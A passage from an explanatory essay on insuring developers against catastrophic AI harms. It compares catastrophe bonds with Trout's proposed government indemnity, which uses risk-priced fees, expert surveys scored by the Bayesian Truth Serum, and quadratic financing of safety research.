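Their formula suggests that a rich developer has little reason to buy one voluntarily. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of losing $500 million. Its average yearly loss is $10 million, with a standard deviation of $70 million. Full cover at a 10% coupon costs $50 million a year, which is $40 million more than the average loss. If this were the developer's only risk, the cover would be worth buying if λ were above about 0.57 (40 ÷ 70). But if the developer's profits already have a standard deviation of $5 billion for unrelated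 reasons, this risk raises it by only about $0.5 million, and the cover is worth buying only if λ is above about 80.

The developer could instead keep $500 million in reserve. Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that money in escrow would still be there for victims if the developer or an insurer went bankrupt. This protects victims but gives the developer little reason to pay. A legal requirement might therefore be necessary, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks the largest possible shift from current practice.

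The bonds would also provide very little cover. According to EconoFact, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. That is at least three times what Reti and Weil's bonds would provide for five developers combined. They describe their figure as a floor, but even $5 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from a long power grid failure.

Papyshev and colleagues avoid this objection by leaving extreme scenarios out of their proposal. Some of the harms they consider are much smaller. In one example, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after its Gemini model falsely named a man as the owner of a betting site. A $400 million bond would cover about 100,000 such awards.

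### A government indemnity with risk-priced fees

Investors in a catastrophe bond must put up the full potential payout in advance. Covering a $1 trillion disaster this way would take about fifteen times the value of today's catastrophe-bond market. A government can promise more because it can tax and borrow after the disaster.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would cover developers' liability for disasters too large to insure. Developers would pay a fee based on the estimated risk before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Nuclear operators in the United States have paid for a similar indemnity, but their fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more safely.

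Suppose experts think that a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. The same sum would pay one year's interest on a $1 billion catastrophe bond with a 10% coupon.

Trout would estimate the chances by surveying experts, including the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents predict that 20% of the group will put the risk above 1%, and 30% do. Everyone who gave that answer earns

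ln(30 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.41

points, which the government converts into money. People who sincerely hold a view tend to expect others to share it more often than the group predicts, so they do best by answering honestly if they believe that most others will too.

Developers would also have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee and making sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The government would fine developers that coordinated their answers. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

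The fees could help to pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with many supporters. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, it receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

in total. A project with $4 million from one developer gets nothing extra. If four developers give it $1 million each, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This rewards research that several developers find useful, although companies might try to exploit it by agreeing to support one another's projects.

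Investors in a catastrophe bond have one clear advantage over Trout's experts, because they lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. The survey rewards experts according to what other experts say, so a mistake they all share could go unpunished. But bond investors can lose no more than their principal. If a disaster would use up a $500 million bond, they have no reason to ask whether the total damage would be $1 billion or $1 trillion, a difference that Trout's fee could reflect.

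The fee could also reflect the risk of extinction. No payout could help anyone afterwards, but the government would collect the fee before training began, so a higher fee for a more dangerous model could still persuade a developer to make it safer or not to train it. Tarn would pay nothing for a training run it cancelled, and if it paused for six months, it could delay paying the fee for its next model.
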